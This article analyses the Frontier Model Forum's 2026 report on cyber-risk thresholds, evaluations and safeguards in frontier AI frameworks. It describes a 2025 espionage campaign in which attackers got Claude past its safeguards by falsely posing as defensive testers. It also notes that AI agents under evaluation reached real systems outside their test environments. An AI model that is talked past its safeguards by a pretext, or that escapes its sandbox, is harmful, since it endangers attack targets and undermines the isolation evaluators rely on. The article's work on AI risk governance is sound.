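# The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 Report on Managing Advanced Cyber Risks

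## What the report is and how it came about

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* is a technical report on how six large AI developers decide that a model's hacking ability has become dangerous, and what they do then. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published it on February 13, 2026, under the names of two of its working groups, Frontier AI Frameworks and AI-Cyber. The contents come from expert discussions among the member firms. The Forum presents them as an emerging industry consensus on what level of cyber capability is dangerous, how to test whether a model has reached it, and how to manage the risk once it has.

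The 28-page report follows that order. The first part covers threat models and thresholds, the second covers capability tests, the third covers safeguards against misuse, and the fourth covers tests of those safeguards. A short closing part describes unfinished work, and an appendix lists more than 40 public documents on AI hacking evaluations.

### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to news items in the Forum's *Publications* list. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three criteria for membership. A firm must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a documented record of safety work, and intend to contribute.

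The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model can therefore qualify without being the best on the market. The Forum chose this fairly loose definition so that more developers could take part.

The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help firms, governments and researchers share information. The cyber report belongs to the first mandate. Under the third, the member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI.

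### Frontier frameworks and the problem of cyber

A frontier framework is a document that sets out how a developer will identify and manage severe risks from its most capable models. The first ones date from late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR wrote a primer on the idea. Many more appeared after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to identify and manage intolerable risks from advanced models and to publicly explain how they would do so.

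By April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 major developers with a published framework. Six were Forum members, and the other six included xAI, Nvidia and Cohere. So the "industry consensus" in the cyber report is a consensus among six firms, and developers outside the Forum may or may not share it.

Frameworks cover only some of the harms an AI model might cause. In its June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum lists four features of the risks that frameworks suit. First, the model adds risk beyond what existing tools create. Second, the harm would be severe and large in scale, on the order of tens of billions of dollars if it is economic. Third, there is a credible path from the model to the harm. Fourth, the harm could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure fits this description, and all six member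 firms list advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

The core of a framework is a rule that if a model can do a certain thing, the developer must take certain steps before going further. The condition is a threshold, a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which the developer must assess further or add safeguards. Suppose a firm sets its threshold at the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in popular software without human help. The firm runs a capability assessment, which consists of tests and an expert reading of the results. If the model falls short of the threshold, the firm doesn't have to do anything more. If the model reaches it, the firm adds safeguards, which are measures that make misuse harder or less harmful. The firm must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release or further training.

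The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds in sequence, the first for a model's capability and the second for the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A model that crosses the first can still go on sale if its safeguards satisfy the second. The Forum argues that this design lets a firm put off spending on safeguards until there is a risk to guard against, while deciding in advance what will require it to act.

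Most cyber thresholds depend on uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. If a search engine would have helped the attacker just as much, the model provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Developers can measure uplift against either a fixed or a moving baseline. A fixed historical baseline keeps the standard constant, but the Forum notes that it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors continue to use weaker safeguards. A moving baseline counts only what a new model adds to the tools available at the time, so each model may seem to add little danger even as the total grows, which the Forum calls "risk creep". The Forum regards the choice of baseline as unresolved.

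Cyber is a hard domain for this scheme because the relevant capabilities are dual-use. A model that can find a flaw in a web server helps both the criminal who wants to break in and the engineer who wants to patch it first. The stakes are highest with a zero-day, a software flaw that has no patch because those who could fix it don't know about it. A developer that blocks all help with finding such flaws deprives defenders of a tool, while allowing all of it helps attackers. The Frontier Model Forum therefore expects firms to weigh the benefit to defenders when they judge the risk. It adds that new vulnerabilities appear while vendors patch old ones, and that a capability that is advanced today may become routine defensive practice later. A firm's thresholds can therefore become outdated.

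The Frontier Model Forum has published more on biology and cyber than on any other domain. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) cautions that information alone may not be enough to make a biological weapon, because the attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. An attacker on a computer network needs neither, so an AI developer has fewer physical barriers to count on if its own safeguards fail.

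### The report's place in its series

The cyber report is the fifth in the series "Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks". The Frontier Model Forum started the series in April 2025 because firms agreed on the broad structure of a framework but differed considerably in how they implemented it. The Forum wanted to document current practice and support the development of standards. It also thought common methods would let outsiders compare different firms' safety assurances.

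The first four reports cover frameworks in general. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) is about testing, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) is about choosing which risks to cover and where to set thresholds, *Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025) is about safeguards, and *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) is about outside checks. The Forum announced all four topics at the start but did not announce a report on a single kind of risk. The cyber report came six months after the fourth report and is the first to apply the general method to one domain. As of September 10, 2026, the Forum's publication list showed no other report of this kind.

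A similar report on biology may have seemed less necessary because the Forum had already covered the subject in short issue briefs. It published four between December 2024 and July 2025, on types of evaluation, how much of the results to disclose, thresholds, and safeguards against misuse. A fifth, on AI agents and biological tools, followed in July 2026. The cyber report combines a threshold, a taxonomy of tests and a taxonomy of safeguards, which roughly correspond to the subjects of three separate biology briefs.

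The Forum credits a wider range of contributors for its biosafety work than for its cyber report. The biosafety thresholds brief drew on discussions among member firms "and the wider biosafety community", with participants from academia, government and industry. According to the annual report, the Forum also held working-group meetings every two months with internal and external biosafety experts, which helped inform three of the briefs. For the cyber report, the Forum credits only discussions among member firms. Outside specialists may still have contributed, since the Forum promises on its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page to collaborate with external technical experts and conduct a rigorous expert review before publication, but the report names none. This matters because one of the report's larger claims is that the firms' thresholds reflect an emerging consensus "in the cybersecurity community",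 and six AI developers with strong security teams are not a representative sample of that community.

The cyber report's paragraph on how much evidence a threshold decision needs also repeats the biology brief almost word for word, with "cyber" in place of "biosafety". The Forum cites the similarity between cyber thresholds and those in other domains as a sign of convergence, but this is weak evidence, because the same six firms wrote both sets of thresholds and the Forum described both from one template.

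### Description and advice

The report is not binding. Each member firm's commitments are in its own framework, and the Frontier Model Forum claims no power to enforce them. The Forum says that its list of safeguards "is not prescriptive" and that it does not recommend an ideal combination. Much of the rest of the report describes practices found in most frameworks or at several firms.

The Forum gives advice as well as surveying what firms do. It says that companies "should" write detailed threat scenarios, and that developers "should" base a threshold decision on several evaluations and keep monitoring their safeguards after release. Some of the advice is more tentative and uses "may" or "could". For example, the Forum suggests that it may be useful to agree on what counts as "significant" uplift. Advice and descriptions of current practice often appear in the same paragraph, so readers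 have to check the verb in each sentence to tell them apart.

A sentence about kill chains, the sequences of steps an attacker must take to develop and carry out a cyberattack, differs between the PDF and the web copy of the report. In the PDF, the Frontier Model Forum writes that companies "should articulate" clear kill chains. In the web copy, as it stood in May 2026, it writes that they "often articulate" them, which turns a recommendation into a claim about existing practice. The surrounding text gives that claim only modest support, since the Forum writes that "several" firms have built AI-cyber threat modeling into their risk management. The other "should" sentences on threat modeling are the same in both versions.

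### The Forum's interest

The Forum is funded by fees from the firms whose practices it surveys, and representatives of those firms make up its board. Its operating revenue was about $3 million in the 2025 financial year. Four of the six board members listed in the annual report work in policy, public affairs or global affairs at their companies. Closeness to the firms helps the report, because the people who write and apply the frameworks know things that outsiders do not. It probably also affects the tone, though that doesn't make the report wrong. The Forum acknowledges gaps in the frameworks taken together, for instance that they generally contain little about highly skilled attackers, but it grades no individual firm and calls no member's threshold too weak.

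People have been suspicious of the Forum's motives since its four founders announced it. At the time, Fortune (2023) interviewed Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School and author of a book on lobbying, who said that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying, and that companies visit policymakers on behalf of their shareholders. He expected lawmakers to treat the Forum cautiously but to make use of it, since they would need the industry's expertise.

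The Forum replies that it does not lobby and that it exists partly to share information. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, repeated this on June 4, 2026, when he testified before a cybersecurity subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) said he would inform the debate rather than advocate specific policy measures. He endorsed no bill, but he did urge policymakers to build on existing information-sharing channels rather than create new ones, and he asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows firms to share. That could count as lobbying under Fagan's broad definition.

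### Use since publication

Meserole cited the cyber report in a footnote to the same testimony as an example of the Forum's guidance on frontier AI security. This put the report before Congress, but it isn't evidence that others have used the report, because Meserole directs the Forum.

A US project is under way to write a formal standard for frontier frameworks, which would spread the idea further than any Forum report can. The standard's working name is INCITS 594, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, develops standards under accreditation from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice of June 16, ANSI invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part, and listed advanced cybersecurity threats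 among the dangers the standard should address. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes the INCITS committee on AI as led by the private sector and as representing the United States in international work on AI standards, so a text agreed there could also be used in other countries.

The frameworks the report would build on did not come from formal standards work. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), by researchers from MIT, Yale and other institutions, compared them with international risk management standards and found where the two agree, where they diverge and how each could strengthen the other.

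The Forum has ties to the INCITS project. Meserole endorsed the standard in ANSI's notice, and the programme for ANSI's July 2026 summit listed him as moderator of a session on it with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. An undated list of committee officers on INCITS's *AI* page also includes a vice chair from Google and an international representative from Microsoft, both Forum member firms. However, ANSI's notice does not mention the cyber report, and participants from outside the Forum can argue for something different.

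## Describing the threat and setting a threshold

A firm can't say how much hacking ability is too much until it has worked out who might misuse the model, against which targets, and at what point in an attack the model's help would matter. The Frontier Model Forum calls this work threat modelling and takes the method from cybersecurity and national security. The results should shape the threshold. A firm that mainly fears small criminal groups stealing company secrets has reason to set a different threshold than a firm that mainly fears an attack on a power grid.

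### Modelling the threat

Describing the threat starts with a kill chain, the sequence of steps in an attack from scouting the target to doing the damage. The Forum points firms to existing schemes: Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which follows an attack from stage to stage; MITRE ATT&CK, which catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques; and STRIDE, which sorts threats by type. Splitting an attack into steps is useful because a model may help a great deal with one step and hardly at all with the next. For example, a model that writes persuasive phishing emails is little help to an attacker who doesn't know how to move through a company's network once someone clicks.

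A firm should also state its assumptions, including what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, which vulnerabilities the analysis covers, what the attackers want, and how capable they are. Attackers can range from novices to advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded groups that often work for states. Stating these assumptions at least lets critics see what the firm left out.

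Scenarios usually begin with the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure or large economic losses from data breaches. Firms can identify these by studying past disasters (the Forum mentions the Morris Worm of 1988 and the NotPetya malware of 2017), consulting experts, or holding workshops for AI researchers and security specialists. For each scenario, firms should then specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the kill chain and the estimated impact. They can later use the same scenarios to test their safeguards.

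The firm then looks for bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers back today, which can occur at any stage of the kill chain. Suppose a criminal group can easily buy stolen passwords but has nobody who can find new flaws in a target's software. A model that finds flaws would help this group much more than one that helps with passwords, so the firm should concentrate its safeguards on flaw-finding. The Forum suggests workshops on how new AI abilities might turn into new attack methods, and tabletop exercises that mix AI exploitation with ordinary hacking techniques.

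Firms can check this analysis against data on real attacks. The Forum recommends the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most critical security flaws in web applications, and M-Trends, the security company Mandiant's report on the incidents it responds to. Both help a developer see where a model could reduce the cost or labor of an attack. The Forum also wants firms to keep updating their threat models, including the assumptions behind them, as they learn from incidents, security research and their own tests.

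The advice is weakest on the link between threat models and tests. Firms "should" write detailed scenarios, but they need only "consider" mapping each threat to the tests that would detect it. Without that mapping, a firm's threat model and tests could each be careful but have little to do with each other. Even the Forum's own example uses a test that is only loosely related to cyberattacks. It suggests that a firm might judge how feasible a threat is from the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix bugs in ordinary software.

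### A real case: the 2025 espionage campaign

Three months before the Forum published its advice, Anthropic disclosed a real attack that provides material for such a scenario. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on November 13, 2025, describes an operation that the company had detected in mid-September. The attacker was a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic designated GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's figures, as summarized in the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group tried to infiltrate about 30 targets worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude, Anthropic's model, carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently.

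Most of the Forum's scenario fields are easy to fill in from this case. The attacker is a state-sponsored group. The main technique is to automate the intrusion with a commercial AI model by falsely claiming to be a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests. Under "exploited vulnerabilities" an analyst would normally list flaws in the targets' software, but an AI developer should probably also list the flaw in its own model, since Claude's safety features failed when the attackers lied about who they were. For the kill chain, a share of 80 to 90 percent suggests that Claude helped at many stages rather than removing just one bottleneck. The impact is the theft of information, which is harder to price than a power cut.

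The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and it depends on what one counts. The 10 to 20 percent that people did could include the most important decisions. Underhill (2025), in *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*, puts the AI's share of the intrusion activity at up to 90 percent, but this figure comes from Anthropic's findings and is not an independent check.

The case falls into a gap that the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. The Forum says frameworks mostly address AI lowering the barrier for people with little skill, and generally set no thresholds for what skilled, well-resourced groups might do with a model. It says such groups may be less of a worry because they may get less immediate value from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms, but that they could still do great harm.

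GTG-1002 counts against both reasons. The group valued Claude enough to hand over most of the work, and international norms did not stop it from targeting government agencies. However, the case doesn't establish how much uplift the group received. A skilled team might have broken into the same organisations without AI, only more slowly or with more staff. If so, the model mainly saved labour, and a threshold based on whether AI gives attackers new skills would miss the harm. The Forum also leaves open whether to define uplift by what a model does for one attacker or by its cumulative effect across many. The cumulative effect matters because a large number of slightly better novices could also overwhelm defenders.

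### Four kinds of threshold

Once a firm has a threat model, it has to decide what its threshold will measure. The four options date back to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2025 issue brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Training compute is easy to measure, and so far models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But algorithms have improved, and developers may now be able to build a high-risk model with less compute than people once thought necessary. A compute threshold can therefore miss a small model that is good at hacking and flag many harmless large models for evaluation. The Forum concludes that compute is at best an initial filter.

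A risk threshold is a limit on estimated harm, usually stated as a probability and a severity. A firm might refuse to release a model if it thought the yearly chance of the model contributing to a $10 billion attack was above one in a thousand. Risk thresholds address what people care about, and they work in aviation, where regulators limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Those regulators have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little such history, and their models may fail in new ways, so any such estimate would be mostly guesswork. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, and the Forum thinks people from across the AI lifecycle need to be involved in that decision.

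A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Most frameworks use capability thresholds because capability indicates danger more directly than compute does and is easier to measure than risk. Their main weakness is that they ignore context. A model that can find flaws is more dangerous when anonymous users have access to it than when only a few vetted security teams do.

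To set an outcome threshold, a firm lists outcomes it considers intolerable, describes how someone could use a model to cause them, and tests whether its model would make that possible. Meta, the only member firm to use this approach, sets its moderate and high levels by how much uplift a model gives toward a scenario, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Meta says it will stop developing a model that reaches the critical level if it can't mitigate the risk. Outcome thresholds suit dual-use abilities because they focus on the harm rather than on a skill that defenders also need, but it is hard to write scenarios that are both realistic and complete.

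In practice these categories overlap. The Forum classes Google's threshold as a capability threshold, but Google's wording refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is close to a risk threshold without the numbers. Meta's first outcome, the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, could as easily be called a capability.

For frontier risks in general, the Forum suggests that a mixed approach may help. A firm would first use training compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look. It would then compare each of these with a reference model to see whether the new one is materially more capable in ways that matter for the risk. If it isn't, the firm could presumably rely on what it already knows about the reference model. This would save a lot of testing, but it only identifies which models to examine, and the firm still needs a threshold for deciding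 which ones are dangerous. Because the approach screens by compute first, it could also miss the small but dangerous models that the Forum warned about in 2025.

### How far the six firms agree

The Forum claims that the firms' thresholds typically converge on two forms. A model meets the first, "non-expert uplift", if it significantly helps people with limited cybersecurity expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. An AI system meets the second, "autonomous cyberattack", if it can carry out an end-to-end attack, from choosing a target to causing the harm, without human intervention.

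The report also quotes the firms' thresholds side by side. The table below shows which firms mention each of four elements in the quoted wording.

| Firm | Low-skilled attacker | Zero-days or new vulnerabilities | End-to-end automation | Hardened or best-practice targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No ("moderately skilled") | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | No | No |
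| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **1** | **5** | **2** | **3** |

Neither of the two supposedly core thresholds has support from most companies. Only Microsoft mentions a low-skilled attacker, and only Meta and OpenAI mention end-to-end automation. The companies agree most on zero-days. The Forum's claim that "nearly every company" treats their discovery as a major marker holds up well.

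A looser reading supports the Forum's account somewhat. A threshold that mentions no particular attacker also covers novices, and Anthropic's entry includes automating sophisticated attacks, though it doesn't say "end-to-end". Amazon's includes automating the development and exploitation of vulnerabilities, which is part of an attack. The Forum also loosens its own definition. It first describes the autonomous threshold as an attack "without human intervention", then as automating "portions or the entirety" of an attack, and later refers to attacks that are "fully, or mostly" automated. Whether the espionage campaign meets the threshold depends on which wording is used. People did at least a tenth of the work, so it wasn't "without human intervention", but it was arguably mostly automated, and AI clearly carried out portions of it.

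The looser reading also suggests that the gap for skilled attackers may lie more in how firms interpret and test their thresholds than in how they worded them. Four of the six firms specify no attacker in the quoted wording, so it doesn't exclude state groups. Microsoft's critical level explicitly covers a model that enables "a well-resourced and expert actor" to develop and execute novel strategies against hardened targets.

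The firms all cover zero-days but set their thresholds at different levels. A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it gives a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation. Microsoft includes zero-day discovery in its high level, as one way a model might help a low-to-medium skilled attacker cause serious disruption. A model reaches OpenAI's critical level if it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. A model that helped a security student find and exploit a few valuable flaws might well cross Amazon's threshold while falling far short of OpenAI's critical one. The level also determines when a firm must apply safeguards. METR quotes OpenAI's rule that a model at the high level needs them before release, while one at the critical level needs them during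 development as well.

The Forum notes under its table that it includes only thresholds "where there is consensus", but two entries are hard to fit into any consensus. Google's threshold is a single general sentence that doesn't specify an attacker, technique or target. Meta's third outcome is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which no other firm lists, although Microsoft mentions phishing at its medium level. Including only points of agreement also weakens the table as evidence, since it can't show how much the firms disagree.

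METR's collection, published two months earlier, quotes essentially the same cyber thresholds for the six member firms as the Forum's report and no additional ones, so the Forum probably didn't leave out any major disagreement among its members. METR includes more detail from Meta, which attaches some measurable conditions to its outcomes. For zero-days, the model must find flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more on average to find, and do so either quickly or for much less than the black-market price.

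Developers outside the Forum show less sign of convergence. Magic, a small AI developer, sets a threshold at cutting an expert attacker's costs for finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten. It also describes a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million of compute, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, asks whether a model can automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage to secured or unsecured targets. xAI had no specific cyber threshold in the policy METR quotes. It relied on its basic refusal policy, on the grounds that outside assessments put its models below a human professional.

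Lawmakers and regulators have come closer to the Forum's two thresholds. METR quotes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which counts "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" as part of cyber risk. California's Senate Bill 53 covers a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, if a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. These texts give the two-threshold idea some support from outside the six firms, though they don't specify where a developer should set the level.

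### Words without definitions

Much of the disagreement about levels comes from imprecise adjectives. The Forum acknowledges that firms describe the uplift that concerns them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without saying how much that is. Suppose a model cuts the time a novice needs for an intrusion from ten days to six. One firm could call that significant and add safeguards, while another could call it minor and release the model, and both would be following their frameworks. The Forum says this subjectivity makes it hard to compare firms.

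Descriptions of targets have the same problem. Meta refers to "best-practice" protection, and Microsoft and OpenAI to "hardened" systems, but the Forum finds limited consensus on best practice in security. It suggests that the industry may need to agree on what "state of the art" security means. The need is more pressing for firms that sign the EU Code, which requires them to define measurable risk tiers. Magic's factor of ten and Meta's month of expert work show that developers can put numbers in a cyber threshold, but nobody has shown that those numbers are right.

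### Anthropic's entry and its later policy

One of the six entries, Anthropic's, was not a formal threshold. The Forum's table is accurate as of January 2026, when Anthropic was operating under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a passage of that policy quoted by METR, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed significant investigation and wrote that "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". It promised to consult experts, test its models and document any notable results, but left open whether stronger safeguards would be necessary, partly because defenders might use the same abilities. The Forum lists this passage as a capability threshold like the others. The other five firms had formal cyber thresholds, four of which mentioned zero-days or new vulnerabilities.

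The entry was also out of date within eleven days of the report's publication, because Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite, on February 24, 2026. The threshold table in the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development, but not cyber. The thresholds are now attached to recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own. The policy lists the company's own plans separately.

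Later revisions haven't added a cyber threshold. Anthropic's notes on its spring 2026 updates mention none, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8, has the same four subjects in its table. Anthropic says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it handles other risks through its usage policy and addresses laws such as Senate Bill 53 in separate documents, so the lack of a cyber threshold doesn't mean the company stopped working on cyber risk. The policy's examples of catastrophe are also extreme, including existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic may have judged that most cyberattacks are less severe than that.

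Still, in the same month that the Forum announced an emerging consensus on cyber thresholds, Anthropic, a member firm that had never formally set one, rewrote its policy and again did not include one. In May 2026, the web copy of the Forum's report still had the old Anthropic entry. The other five entries are also current only as of January 2026, so a firm's current framework is a better starting point for anyone who wants to hold it to its threshold.

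## Judging whether a model has reached a threshold

Firms run capability assessments to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum lists five main methods for testing hacking ability: capture-the-flag exercises, cyber ranges, benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials.

### The five methods

In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), an AI agent has to break into an isolated computer system, or solve a similar security puzzle, to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. These exercises are easy to score, and testers can make them harder as models improve. But they are artificial, because the tester tells the agent exactly what to look for, while a real attacker has to work that out. The agent may also have seen published solutions during training. The Forum adds that testers have no common standard for the tools and other help they give an agent, which makes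 results from different developers hard to compare.

In practice, the differences are large. Amazon gave one of its models 40 public CTF challenges and measured the share it solved in a single response, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). OpenAI gives its model a Linux machine with hacking tools and scores each challenge on whether the model can solve it within 12 attempts, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The same model would probably score far better under OpenAI's rules than under Amazon's.

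A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. The agent has to link many steps, such as stealing a password on one machine and using it to enter another, so a range gives better evidence about whole attacks than a CTF does. The Forum says that ranges have the same problem with uneven tools, and that they may be unrealistic because nobody is defending the network. In 2026, AI agents under cyber evaluation reached real systems outside their test environments, which undercuts the Forum's assumption that such testing is isolated.

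Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks that a firm can run automatically on every new model. Knowledge benchmarks test security knowledge, capability benchmarks test an agent on practical tasks, and safeguard evaluations test how a model responds to harmful requests. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but scores are inflated if the material was in the model's training data. Scores also stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, which is called saturation.

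Red-teaming and controlled trials depend more on people. Red-teamers are security experts who probe a model, for example by asking it to write an exploit, and they can notice dangerous behaviour that standard tests don't cover. In a controlled trial, or uplift study, some participants attempt hacking tasks with an AI model and others attempt them with only ordinary resources such as search engines. The Forum calls both methods more adaptable than automated tests and lists no specific weakness for either. But red-team results depend on who does the probing, and controlled trials need many participants and can take months.

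Firms often test at three points in development. They first test the model without safeguards to find out the most it can do, since a model that refuses to answer may look less capable than it is. They test again with safeguards in place to see how much these reduce harmful abilities. They test a final time as close to release as possible, because training after the earlier tests can make the model more capable.

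### Deciding on cumulative evidence

The Forum's central recommendation is to base a threshold decision on several evaluations and other sources of evidence, because a single result is unlikely to settle the matter. It suggests including bottleneck assessments, which test whether a model could get attackers past one of today's bottlenecks. In each case, the tester asks whether the model does the task significantly better than other available resources. The Forum names five tasks:

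- helping to plan an attack, for example by collecting information on targets
- finding a new zero-day exploit, or helping someone find one
- developing complex malware, or helping someone develop it
- gaining higher privileges or moving from machine to machine inside a system, or helping someone do so
- carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target without human help

These tasks differ greatly in difficulty. One of the Forum's examples of attack planning is gathering public information about cybersecurity threats, which Microsoft places at the lowest of its four risk levels. But a model that could autonomously attack a hardened target would already meet the Forum's "autonomous cyberattack" threshold, so it would hardly need to pass the other four tests.

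The Forum wants firms to consider the five tasks together, but it doesn't say how many a model must manage, how reliably, or which combination is enough. It says the field is too new to know. As with the vague adjectives in the thresholds, firms could make opposite decisions based on identical results. A firm reluctant to add safeguards could also keep asking for more tests, since the Forum doesn't say when the evidence is complete.

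### How much evidence the firms share

The firms agree even less on evidence than on thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members cite in their own documents, and seven are cited by only one firm each. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta all cite Cybench, a set of hacking tasks for AI agents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all cite SWE-bench Verified. Microsoft's only listed benchmark is SecBench, which no other firm cites, and Google's is SWE-bench Verified, which isn't a hacking test.

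The Forum says the list is not comprehensive, and the list includes only public benchmarks, so the real overlap may be greater. OpenAI, for example, relies partly on a cyber range it built. But private tests don't help outsiders compare one firm's models with another's.

Both widely shared benchmarks soon lost most of their usefulness. On February 23, 2026, ten days after the Forum published its report, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every task in Cybench, as Meserole later told Congress. A perfect score on Cybench still shows that a model is capable, but developers can't use the benchmark to tell whether the next model is more dangerous. Meserole also said many public cyber benchmarks were approaching saturation.

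The report's appendix gives a rough picture of which methods researchers use. Of its 44 entries, some of which list several methods, 20 include CTF exercises, eight include a cyber range, two include red-teaming, and two include uplift studies. (One benchmark paper, on CyberGym, seems to be listed twice under slightly different titles.) Uplift studies most directly test the Forum's "non-expert uplift" threshold, but both entries come from Meta in 2024 and probably describe the same experiment, since both concern the Llama 3 models.

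### Trials with human attackers

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's experiment with 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices with technical backgrounds in other fields. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge without an AI model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B. With the model, the novices completed 22 percent more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase, while the experts completed 6 percent fewer phases. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice finished a challenge.

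This was weak evidence even in 2024. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have made the model look more useful than it was. Some participants were also short of time in the second hour or hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers, which could have made it look less useful. Results varied so much between people that the study could have detected only a large effect.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, commissioned a larger trial from the research organisation RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they randomly assigned 157 participants to work with or without AI. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI access raised completion by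 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among more technical participants. But the effects on completing whole attacks were generally not significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. The researchers think AI gave the novices some basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally with every step. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer them. The trial therefore measured the models and their safeguards together, and the uplift from a model without safeguards could be higher.

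Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that novices gain most. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a three-day contest in which the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams became considerably more productive with AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results.

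RAND then gave the same challenges to newer AI agents (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours and usually failed the harder challenges.

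The reassuring result of the human trial was therefore out of date by the time RAND published it in May 2026. The follow-up also makes the Forum's two thresholds harder to tell apart. If an agent can carry out a whole attack, a novice doesn't need to learn anything from it, and a trial that measures how much better people become at hacking could miss most of the danger. The challenges had no active defenders, though, so the follow-up result applies most clearly to systems that nobody is monitoring or patching.

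### Comparing a test result with a threshold

AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, shows how hard it is to compare a test result with a threshold. The range simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnets, according to The Decoder. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps in nine milestones, including stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the range.

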